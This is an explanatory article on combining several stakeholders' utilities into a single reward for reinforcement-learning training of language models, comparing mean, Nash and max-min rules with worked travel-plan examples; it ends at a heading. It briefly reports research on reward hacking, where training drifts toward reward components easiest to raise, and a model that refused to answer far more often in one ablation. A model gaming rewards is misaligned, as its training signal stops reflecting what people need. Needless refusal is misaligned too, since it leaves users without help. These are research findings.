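# Combining Several Stakeholders' Utilities into One Reward for Language Model Training

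## What does it mean to turn several people's interests into one reward?

After training a large language model on large amounts of text, developers commonly improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a rating, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Most such training assumes a single user, whose satisfaction the reward should track. But in some tasks, one response has to serve several people who want different things. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of group travel planning, multi-party negotiation and allocating a committee's resources.

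A response's stakeholders are the people whose interests it must serve. A utility measures how well the response serves one of them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Reinforcement learning uses one number per response, the reward, so a developer has to choose a rule for combining the utilities. The rule determines how much each stakeholder's interests count.

### Three travellers and one plan

Suppose three travellers, A, B and C, must share one itinerary. A has four firm requirements and two softer wishes, C has two of each, and B has only two wishes. Plan P gives them utilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 (figures from a toy example by Zheng and colleagues), while plan Q gives them 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70.

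From P to Q, A gains 0.25, B loses 0.25 and C loses 0.10. P has the higher total (2.15 against 2.05). Q has the higher minimum (0.65 against 0.40) and much lower dispersion, meaning the travellers' utilities are closer together. Two people who agree on every fact about the trip can still choose different plans, because someone who cares about the total will pick P and someone who cares about the worst-off traveller will pick Q.

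### Why training needs one number per response

The utilities have to be combined because the update step uses a single number. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the basic update takes the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make a response more likely, and multiplies it by a scalar, a single number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If three utilities disagree about a response, they don't determine whether the update should make it more or less likely.

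Running a separate update for each traveller does not avoid the choice of how to combine their scores. For any one plan, all three updates would move the model along the same line, forwards or backwards, and in the basic form of the method their net effect equals one update on the sum of the three scores, which gives each traveller equal weight. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the general problem for reward functions such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Usually no single way of responding maximises all of them at once, and the most common workaround is to combine them into one weighted score. The same mathematical obstacle arises when the rewards represent people instead of quality criteria.

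A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known solution, but a travel plan has no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score responses. In the direct version that Zheng and colleagues tested, the judge assesses five aspects of a plan, including fairness between the travellers, and then gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This is holistic scoring, in which the judge never specifies how much each traveller counted. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a more explicit method, in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria. A formula then adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. These weights can be inspected, but they apply to criteria rather than to people.

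### How GRPO uses the number

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, and it came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another instead. The model samples a group of candidate responses (16 per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of its reasoning model), and each gets a reward. The algorithm then computes, for response i,

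Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Aᵢ is the advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the standard form, in which every token of a response receives that response's advantage, so the whole response becomes more or less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each update and how far the model can move from a reference version of itself.

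Suppose plans P and Q are grouped with S, which gives each traveller a utility of 0.60, and T, which gives each 0.40. If the reward is the plain average of the utilities, the rewards for P, Q, S and T are 0.717, 0.683, 0.600 and 0.400. Their mean is 0.600, so the gaps from the mean are 0.117, 0.083, 0 and −0.200. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared gap, is 0.123. Dividing each gap by it gives advantages of 0.95, 0.68, 0 and −1.63. Training therefore reinforces P most and Q somewhat less, leaves S alone, and makes T less likely.

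Now let A count for one half and B and C for one quarter each.

| Plan | Utilities (A, B, C) | Reward, equal weights | Advantage | Reward, A counts half | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.717 | 0.95 | 0.638 | 0.56 |
| Q | 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.683 | 0.68 | 0.675 | 0.91 |
| S | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.00 | 0.600 | 0.21 |
| T | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.400 | −1.63 | 0.400 | −1.68 |

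Q overtakes P, although no plan has changed. Plan S's reward is 0.600 under both sets of weights, yet its advantage rises from zero to 0.21 because the group's mean has fallen. In GRPO, the advantage depends only on a reward's relative position within the group, so adding the same amount to all four rewards, or doubling them all, would leave every advantage unchanged. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations then add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, as Shen and colleagues note, so the model learns nothing from it.

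Under equal weights, P leads Q by only 0.033, so a scoring error slightly larger than that is enough to reverse which of the two the model learns to prefer.

### Estimation and aggregation

Building such a reward involves estimation, which is judging how well a response serves each stakeholder, and aggregation, which is combining those judgments into one number. One of the real queries in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues concerns a weekend trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou for three people: a photographer who likes quiet places, a person with limited mobility who cannot hike, and a person on a tight schedule who wants to see the popular sights. A careful reader of the itinerary can tell whether it includes a hike, which is a matter of estimation. Deciding how much the photographer's pleasure may count against the difficulty for the traveller with limited mobility is a matter of aggregation.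 Zheng and colleagues point out that the response itself cannot settle this second question, because the answer depends on a judgment about whose needs matter more.

Written generally, the reward for a response y with n stakeholders is

R(y) = W(u₁(y), …, uₙ(y)),

where uᵢ(y) is the utility of stakeholder i and W is the aggregation rule. The simplest W is a weighted sum,

R(y) = w₁u₁(y) + … + wₙuₙ(y),

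in which the aggregation weights wᵢ are zero or more and add up to one. For the three travellers it is easy to find where the decision turns. Give A the weight w and split the rest evenly between B and C. Plan P then scores 0.875 − 0.475w and plan Q scores 0.70 − 0.05w, so Q wins as soon as w exceeds about 0.41. Equal weights (0.33 for A) fall on one side of that line and a weight of one half falls on the other. W need not be a sum at all; it could, for instance, return only the lowest utility.

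A weighted sum also assumes, even if no one states it, that 0.70 means the same thing for A as for B. Suppose the judge used a compressed scale for B, halving B's utilities to 0.475 for P and 0.35 for Q. With equal weights, the averages become 0.558 and 0.567, and Q wins. Halving B's scale has the same effect on the ranking as halving B's weight. Economists have long disputed whether utilities can be compared between people. Lambert notes that well-known impossibility theorems in social choice, the theory of collective decisions, rule out meeting all fairness criteria at once, and that some theorists respond by assuming, as a weighted sum does, that such comparisons are possible.

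### One agent with several principals

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give a formal account of the wider problem in terms borrowed from economics, where a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. With one principal, each action has one utility and the agent picks the action with the highest. With N principals, the agent should choose the action a that solves

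maximise Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of user i, given that user's private context Cᵢ and level of authority pᵢ. The weights wᵢ come from outside the agent. F is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information C_share and on an explicit policy Π. The policy contains hard rules of two kinds, which forbid the agent to satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with higher authority, or to reveal a user's private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

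The permitted set F is a useful addition to the weighted sum. If plan P includes a climb that A physically cannot make, the sum may still favor P because the gains to B and C outweigh the loss to A. Leaving such plans out of F excludes P however much B and C would enjoy it. Some problems that look like questions about weights may therefore be better handled by limiting which plans can be chosen under any weights.

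Yang and colleagues used this account to test existing models, not to train one. Their scenarios use simulated users and set the priorities in advance. One ranks users by authority, another lists who may see what, and a meeting-scheduling task weights people equally but has required attendees. When a single organiser did all the talking in the scheduling task, with the same participants and constraints, the share of successful meetings rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four models. Keeping track of several independent people is evidently hard for these models even when the rule for weighing them is simple. The researchers link the difficulty to training, which usually places all instructions under one user role and reduces preferences to one scalar reward for an average or aggregated user. They leave cases where the weights differ between people or tasks to future work.

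### People and quality criteria

In most research on combined rewards, the n terms in the formula represent criteria rather than people. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for accuracy and a reward for correct formatting, added with equal weight. Other developers combine rewards for helpfulness and safety. A reward component is any separate score that enters the combined reward, whether it represents a person or a criterion.

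A weighted sum hides the individual scores behind it, whether they belong to criteria or to people. With equal weights, plan P earns the same reward as a plan that gives every traveller 0.717. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this loss of information with criteria as the components. It reports that fixed weights steer training towards whichever components are easiest to raise or give the densest signal. That mechanism doesn't require the components to be criteria, so fixed weights could plausibly also steer training towards travellers who are easy to please, though the paper's experiments did not test this.

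The choice of weights carries over much less well. A criterion such as accuracy stays the same across prompts, so a developer can tune its weight over thousands of them. "Traveller 2" is a different person each time. Zheng and colleagues stress that the number, identity and constraints of the stakeholders change with each query, so the weights need to come from a rule applied to each prompt rather than from one tuned list. The trade-offs also differ morally. When a response gives up some neatness for accuracy, the same user bears the loss and enjoys the gain, whereas B's good holiday does not compensate A for a bad one.

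Scoring by criteria still requires weighing people's interests against each other. One scoring scheme in the same experiments gave 30 per cent of the total to constraint satisfaction and 15 per cent to fairness. To score a group plan on constraint satisfaction, a judge has to decide whose constraints matter more, and that decision is hidden inside the criterion's score.

### When weights depend on the responses

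Aggregation weights can be the same for every response to a prompt, or they can vary. Four kinds of variation need separate treatment, because they have different causes:

1. A judge that picks the weights while it scores may pick different ones from one evaluation to the next, although the prompt and the stakeholders are the same, which is weight drift.
2. A fixed, nonlinear function of the utilities can give extra influence to whoever fares worst under the response at hand, so that the effective weights move while the formula stays the same.
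3. In GDPO, a method that *JudgePanel* (2026) summarises, the algorithm normalises each reward component separately, so a component's influence depends on how the other responses in the group scored on it.
4. The weights can follow the state of training, as in the method of Yuan and colleagues, which shifts weight towards criteria that lag, fluctuate or have stopped improving.

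## Which rules can combine the utilities, and what does each one favour?

Most proposals for the aggregation rule build on one of three. With equal weights they are:

- the mean, (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n
- the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)
- the minimum, the lowest of u₁, …, uₙ

The mean is the weighted sum with every weight set to 1/n, and economists call it the utilitarian rule. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the Nash product, which John Nash introduced in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Taking the root keeps the result between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The minimum is called the egalitarian, max-min or Rawlsian rule. The last name refers to John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by the position of the worst-off.

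### Three rules and four plans

Here are the rewards each rule gives the four travel plans, and the resulting GRPO advantages of P and Q.

| Rule | P | Q | S | T | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.717 | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.99 | 1.21 |

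The mean favours P, as before. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes rather than absolute ones. Moving from P to Q multiplies A's utility by about 1.63, B's by 0.74 and C's by 0.88. The product of these factors is about 1.05, so the geometric mean is slightly higher for Q.

Under the minimum, Q gets the highest reward by a wide margin. P gets the same reward as T, although P gives B 0.95 and C 0.80 while T gives them 0.40 each, so in this group GRPO would discourage P as strongly as T. The minimum satisfies monotonicity because it never falls when one traveller gains and nobody loses, but it doesn't always rise. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, require strict monotonicity, under which such a gain must increase the total welfare. Their egalitarian rule therefore breaks ties by the next-lowest utility, then the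 one after that. A developer who needs a single number can get a similar effect by adding a small multiple of the mean to the minimum.

The mean has the opposite weakness. Fan and colleagues point out that it ranks an outcome of 10 for one user and 0 for another above an outcome of 4 for each. Changing the weights doesn't solve this in general, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain for one person can always outweigh any loss to another.

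### A family that contains all three

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

M_p(u) = [(u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n]^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The power mean of the utilities is the ordinary mean when its exponent p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this family of rules to combine the interests of several parties. Economists call it the isoelastic family and often write the exponent as 1 − α, where α is the degree of aversion to inequality.

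Lowering p gives more influence to whoever has the least utility. Plan P ranks higher than plan Q when p is above about 0.23, and Q ranks higher when p is below that. According to Fan and colleagues, every member with p below 1 meets the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that welfare rises when some utility passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. At p = 1 such a transfer leaves welfare unchanged, and the pure minimum meets the principle only when the transfer goes to the worst-off person.

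The family can also include weights, with w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p replacing the plain average inside the brackets. A developer then has two separate controls, weights for whose interests matter more in this task and an exponent for how much it matters that someone is badly off, whoever that is. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses both controls for a related problem, deciding whose preferences to collect when human feedback is scarce. Each simulated person's utility is how accurately the training data represent their preferences. In the paper's approximation, the value of one more human label is the expected improvement, times the person's weight, times that person's current utility (plus a small constant) raised to the power p − 1.

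The weights and the exponent can work against each other. Ding and colleagues prove that if a single option has the highest minimum utility, a sufficiently negative exponent makes that option win under any positive weights. For example, if traveller B has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the weighted sum favours P by 0.880 to 0.695, and the weighted geometric mean also favours P. With p = −5, however, Q wins by 0.694 to 0.618, even though B prefers P. A strongly negative exponent may therefore leave priorities set through the weights with no effect.

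There is no agreed way to pick the exponent p, and trying several values takes a lot of computation. Shapira, Xiong and Singh note in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a nonlinear rule normally requires retraining whenever its parameters change. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University has developed a method that breaks the nonlinear problem into a series of problems with weighted sums, which take less computation to solve. They also build portfolios, which are small sets of trained policies. For each rule in a wide range, at least one policy in the portfolio does nearly as well as possible. The people affected can then choose between a few concrete behaviours instead of debating a value of p.

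### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

Adding up utilities can badly neglect someone, so the rule needs a strong defence. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known one in 1955. He derived the sum from assumptions about risk, whereas Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick had taken it for granted that individual welfare should be added up.

His theorem concerns prospects, which are gambles over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

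1. The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out).

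The conclusion is that overall goodness is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

"Utility" here has the technical meaning that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. The scale runs from 0 for a person's worst outcome to 1 for their best. An outcome has utility 0.6 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 40 per cent chance of the worst.

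Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a derivation that needs almost no mathematics. To apply it to travellers A and B alone, let (a, b) be a plan that gives A utility a and B utility b, and let the overall value be 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1).

Travellers A and B could face either of two coin flips. The joint flip leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The split flip leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, A has an even chance of getting a or 0, and B has an even chance of getting b or 0. Neither traveller has reason to prefer one flip to the other, so by the Pareto principle the flips are equally good overall.

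We can now value the split flip's two outcomes, (a, 0) and (0, b). By the definition of utility, A is indifferent between getting utility a for certain and having probability a of the best outcome. B gets 0 either way, so by the Pareto principle (a, 0) is as good as having probability a of (1, 0). If (1, 0) has overall value w, then (a, 0) has overall value wa. By the same reasoning, (0, b) has overall value vb, where v is the overall value of (0, 1).

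Overall value obeys expected utility theory, so each flip is worth the average value of its two outcomes. The joint flip is worth half the value of (a, b), and the split flip is worth half of wa + vb. Since the flips are equally good, the value of (a, b) must equal wa + vb. Setting a and b to 1 shows that w and v add to 1.

The argument determines the form of the rule but not the weights. The weight w is the overall value of giving A the best plan and B the worst, which someone has to judge. A developer who accepts every premise still has to decide whether A's weight should be 0.33 or 0.50.

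The most common objection, made by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility need not measure well-being. It describes how a person ranks gambles, and that ranking may reflect caution about risk as well as how good the outcomes are. If so, the theorem's sum of utilities is not a sum of well-being, and Harsanyi has not defended utilitarianism.

Travellers might regard a guaranteed satisfaction of 0.60 as equal to an even chance of 0.40 or 0.90, although the gamble averages 0.65. A utility equal to the logarithm of satisfaction fits that attitude exactly. Under Harsanyi's theorem, we would then add up the logarithms, which ranks plans in the same order as the Nash product. So the theorem could support multiplying the judge's satisfaction scores just as well as adding them, depending on how the travellers feel about risk.

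Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being", as the early utilitarians used the word, had no precise numerical scale. Harsanyi therefore had no independent quantity to confuse with von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and he was entitled to make the idea precise in his own way. On her account, the dispute is about the meaning of words. This is a good reply for a philosopher who has no other scale, but it helps less in model training, where the judge's scores provide one. Whether those scores match anyone's attitudes to gambles is a factual question, and there is no particular reason to expect a match when an LLM judge is asked to rate satisfaction from 0 to 1.

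Other critics reject a premise. Some doubt that the overall ranking should obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Others reject the ex-ante Pareto principle because they think equality between people matters in itself. The choice between scoring single responses and scoring averages, discussed below, depends on whether these objections hold.

### What each rule assumes about comparing people

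Every rule assumes that some comparisons between people make sense, but the rules differ in which comparisons they need. Changing the scale of B's utilities shows these differences. Halving the utilities compresses the scale, as in the earlier case. Subtracting 0.60 measures them from a different starting point, for example because B would be fairly content to stay at home.

| Change to B's utilities | Winner by mean | Winner by Nash product | Winner by minimum |
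|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | Q |
| Halved | Q | Q | P |
| Reduced by 0.60 | P | P | P |

Taking the mean requires utilities in comparable units, because halving B's scale changes which option has the highest mean. The utilities don't need a common zero point, since subtracting 0.60 from B's utility lowers P's and Q's totals by the same amount.

The Nash product, by contrast, ranks plans the same way when one person's utilities are rescaled, but the ranking can change when that person's zero point moves. Halving B's utilities halves the product for every plan, so the order stays the same. Fan and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because developers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. But the product needs a meaningful zero for each person. If B's utilities are measured from 0.60, B gains 0.35 from P and only 0.10 from Q. The products become 0.112 for P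 and 0.046 for Q, which changes the choice from Q to P.

In bargaining theory, the zero point for each party is the disagreement value, which is what that party gets if bargaining fails. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, write the Nash rule as the product of the parties' gains over these values. Someone with a good fallback therefore has a stronger claim, since a plan must beat the fallback to count as a gain. In a training pipeline, the zero is often just whatever the scoring prompt describes as "not at all satisfied", with no link to a fallback.

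Data on people's choices may not determine the zero point of each party's utility. In the model of Zhong and colleagues, adding the same constant to all of a party's rewards does not affect which of two responses that party chooses, so the constant cannot be inferred from comparisons. Yet a different constant can change which policy has the highest welfare. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant in advance, and their guarantees are conditional on it.

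If a plan gives one traveller a utility of 0, the Nash product is 0 however well the others do, and its logarithm is minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small positive number to every utility. Ding and colleagues, for example, add 0.5. However, adding a constant makes the Nash product rank plans more as the mean does. For P and Q, adding 0.2 to every utility is enough to give P the higher product again.

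The minimum requires the most direct comparison between people, because it depends on who is worse off. Changing the unit or the starting point of B's scale can change which plan it picks. A distortion that affects everyone in the same way doesn't change the choice, as long as it keeps the scores in the right order across people. For example, if a judge bunches all its scores near the top of the scale but preserves their order, the minimum still picks the same plan, while the mean may not.

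These properties suggest choosing the rule based on which features of the scores are reliable. The Nash product is attractive when stakeholders' scores may not share a unit but their fallback utilities are clear, and the mean is attractive when gains are comparable across stakeholders but there is no clear zero point. Rescaling scores against other sampled responses can also address mismatched units, but it makes each response's reward depend on those other responses.

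### Penalising low scores by design

The power means treat low utility as a matter of degree. A developer may instead want a threshold, below which a response is unacceptable and above which further gains matter less and less. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) designed a transformation for this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They named it after the Inada conditions, economic assumptions under which a starving person values the first piece of bread highly and each further piece less.

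The transformation applies to each reward component r before the components are added:

- if r is at or below the threshold τ, the result is β(r − τ)
- if r is above τ, the result is [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1

Both branches equal 0 at the threshold. The penalty factor β sets how steeply the value drops below it, and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value above it. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula returns the original reward minus the threshold, so the method reduces to an ordinary sum.

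For the travellers, with a threshold of 0.50, γ = 1 and β = 2, the transformation turns A's 0.40 under plan P into −0.20 and the high scores of B and C into 0.37 and 0.26, for a total of 0.43. All three utilities under Q are above the threshold, and their transformed total is 0.50, so Q wins. With β = 1, P would win by 0.53 to 0.50, so the outcome here depends on how heavily the developer penalises utilities below the threshold.

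Maura-Rivero and colleagues combined rewards for two quality criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than the utilities of different people. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on both rewards but transformed only the one for harmlessness. They chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by searching on validation data. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, it judged the answers from the model with the transformed reward more harmless 75 per cent of the time and more helpful 52 per cent of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the figure for harmlessness falls to 61 per cent, because the larger model judged many pairs equally harmless.

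They also switched off each half of the transformation in turn, and most of the benefit evidently came from the extra penalty below the threshold. Without it, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness fell sharply, because the model avoided answering far more often. Removing the discount above the threshold slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness.

The result shows that a developer can reshape one component and improve it without visibly worsening another. It is weaker evidence that the curved shape is necessary, because the baseline weighted both rewards equally, and a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same improvement. Applying the threshold to people would also require a moral judgment that applying it to harmlessness does not, since someone would have to decide what level of satisfaction each traveller is owed. The soft minimum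 and rank-based weights also favour the worst-off, but without a threshold.

### One response or the policy's average

A trained model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its policy is the probability of each possible response. "Maximise the minimum" can therefore mean two things. One can take the lowest utility anyone gets from each response and maximise the average of these minimums over the policy's responses. One can also average each person's utility over the responses first, then maximise the lowest average.

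Suppose a policy serves two people and alternates between a response with utilities (1, 0) and a response with utilities (0, 1). The minimum utility is 0 for every response, so the expected minimum is 0. But each person's expected utility is 0.5, so the minimum of the expected utilities is 0.5. The Nash product also differs, with an expected value of 0 across responses but a value of 0.25 when computed from the expected utilities. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the utilities are averaged before or after they are combined, because an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. For rules that favour equality, the average of the per-response values cannot exceed the value computed from average utilities, by Jensen's inequality.

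Fan and colleagues compare the alternating policy with one that always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. Applying the rule to each outcome favours the steady policy, while applying it to each person's average utility favours the alternating one. They choose to score each outcome, because otherwise a policy that is unfair every time could count as fair.

Only a weighted sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Both people would prefer the alternating policy, which gives each an expected 0.5 rather than slightly less, so the ex-ante Pareto principle ranks it higher. Preferring the steady policy means giving up that principle. Applying an equality-favouring rule to each person's average utility keeps the principle but violates expected utility theory for the overall ranking, because a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then counts as better than either of its possible results.

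A small game from Stastny and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Two players can reach payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and they get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The sum favours (4, 1) and the minimum favours (2, 2). The Nash product ranks them equally, since it is 4 in both cases. Applied to expected payoffs, it favours tossing a fair coin between the two, which gives (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5.

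GRPO assigns a reward to each candidate response, so a welfare rule inside the reward combines the utilities separately for each response. This seems right for a one-off group trip. The three travellers will take only one trip, and a traveller who gets a bad plan doesn't benefit if another sample from the model would have suited them better. Averaging across prompts makes even less sense, because the next prompt involves different people.

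When an assistant serves the same people repeatedly, it can be fair to them over time. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. Taking turns is fair, but the assistant must keep track of who got their favourite last time. The researchers score the whole sequence of choices together, so that alternating counts as fair within a single run. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in general (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P and NP differ), because the problem includes fair division of indivisible goods as a special case. In the same setting, an efficient algorithm can maximise the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

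Zhong and colleagues apply their rules to each party's expected value under the policy across all prompts. A party is a persistent source of preferences, such as a stakeholder group. Their egalitarian policy therefore protects the group that does worst on average, but it may still give that group a bad response to a particular prompt.

### How much the choice of rule matters

The rule decides the winner in the travel example, but the two plans were chosen to make the rules disagree. The choice of rule mattered much less in an early experiment with real people, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements.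 A second model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select one statement. The participants then rated that statement on a seven-point scale.

The researchers compared the mean, the Nash product and the minimum as rules for selecting statements. If the choice of rule mattered, the statements each rule selected should have scored highest on that rule's own measure. No rule showed this advantage. The only difference distinguishable from chance was in the opposite direction, with statements selected by the mean scoring higher on the minimum than statements selected by the minimum.

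Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest agreement, so the rules tended to favour the same statements. The prediction model may also have contributed. The minimum depends on a single predicted score, so one bad prediction can determine it, while errors partly cancel in a mean. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also tested the rules only for choosing among 16 similar finished drafts, all written to win general agreement. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward favours over many updates, so small differences between rules could add up in training in a way that this test would not reveal.

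A theoretical result points to a different kind of similarity. Zhong and colleagues ask how far a policy learned from limited data falls short of the best policy under the chosen rule. Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to

C* √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. Each response has d numerical features, and the parties' preferences vary along only r shared dimensions. The bound may fail with probability δ, and C* measures how well the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it for all three.

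This means that a developer need not avoid the Nash product or the minimum for fear that they require data on an entirely different scale. The three rules can still lead to different policies. Their actual errors can also differ, since C* depends on the best policy, which differs between rules. The proof also assumes that every party's value stays safely above zero. Near zero, the Nash product becomes extremely sensitive to small errors, so the reassurance about data no longer applies.

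Given these two results, choosing a rule is mostly a question of values, though the practical effect of the choice depends on the candidate responses. When some response is good for everyone, the rules tend to select it. They diverge when every available response is bad for somebody, which is also when developers most need a multi-stakeholder reward.

### When everyone's comparisons go into one reward model

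All these rules require a separate utility for each stakeholder, which much preference training doesn't produce. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a single reward model to all the comparisons without recording who made each one. Pooling the comparisons this way is also an aggregation rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half of a population gives three options utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every comparison in the pooled data ends in a tie, so a reward model trained on that data can't identify the middle option as a compromise. The mean doesn't single it out either, since all three options average 0.5. The Nash product and the minimum both rank the middle option highest, but calculating them requires each half's utilities separately.

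Pooling can go wrong even for a developer who only wants the mean. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70 per cent slightly prefer one option, with a utility advantage of 1, and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. If the minority's advantage is 10, the first option's mean utility is 2.3 lower than the second's. The standard method still gives the first option the higher reward, because slightly more than half of the recorded choices favour it. Making the minority's preference even stronger changes almost nothing, since those people already choose their option nearly every time.

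This happens because comparisons show how strong a preference is only when it is mild. People with mild preferences choose somewhat inconsistently, and the degree of inconsistency shows how mild the preference is. People with strong preferences always choose the same way, so their choices don't show whether the stakes for them are large or enormous. Aouad and colleagues show, for normally distributed data, that the standard method in effect weights each person by the variability of their choices, which gives the least weight to those who care most.

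The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, fits the reward model to predict only which option people choose more often, ignoring the margin. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the more popular option also has the higher average utility, so the method recovers the right ranking. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, which did not impose that symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, and the angle between the estimated and true directions of preference from 63 to 41 degrees. But the symmetry condition excludes the case that motivated the method. With a 70 to 30 split and a passionate minority, the more popular option has the lower average utility, and the sign estimator would choose it as well.

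No method can avoid this entirely. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the average utility of the best fixed mix of responses divided by the average utility of the mix that a method learns from comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With one comparison per person, the best possible worst-case guarantee is

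(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β, unrelated to the penalty factor above, says how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility for them. At β = 1 the value is about 1.08, and at β = 10 it is about 5. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because they carry less information about intensity.

Brodkey and colleagues then extend the guarantee from the whole population to each of many overlapping groups. In a test that used human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons for training, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a leading method that treats everyone alike. The improvement comes from giving different groups different responses, which is impossible when three travellers share one itinerary.

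Keeping the parties separate helps with a shared decision. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with conflicting preferences and compared their Nash-based method with two pooled reward models, one that counted every comparison equally and one that gave every party equal total weight. Both pooled models kept a large shortfall in Nash welfare however much data they received. The Nash-based policy also scored higher on both the mean and the minimum than the pooled policy that counted comparisons equally. In that simulation, having separate utilities to combine mattered more than whether the policies were scored by Nash welfare, the mean or the minimum.

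## What goes wrong when the judge sets the weights while it scores?

When a developer lets the LLM judge choose the aggregation weights, the judge sets them anew for each plan. It may give traveller A a weight of 0.33 when it scores plan P and 0.45 when it scores plan Q, so GRPO compares two scores computed with different weights.

Zheng and colleagues measured this weight drift in a travel-planning experiment where the weights applied to people, not to quality criteria.

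### Rewording a plan without changing it

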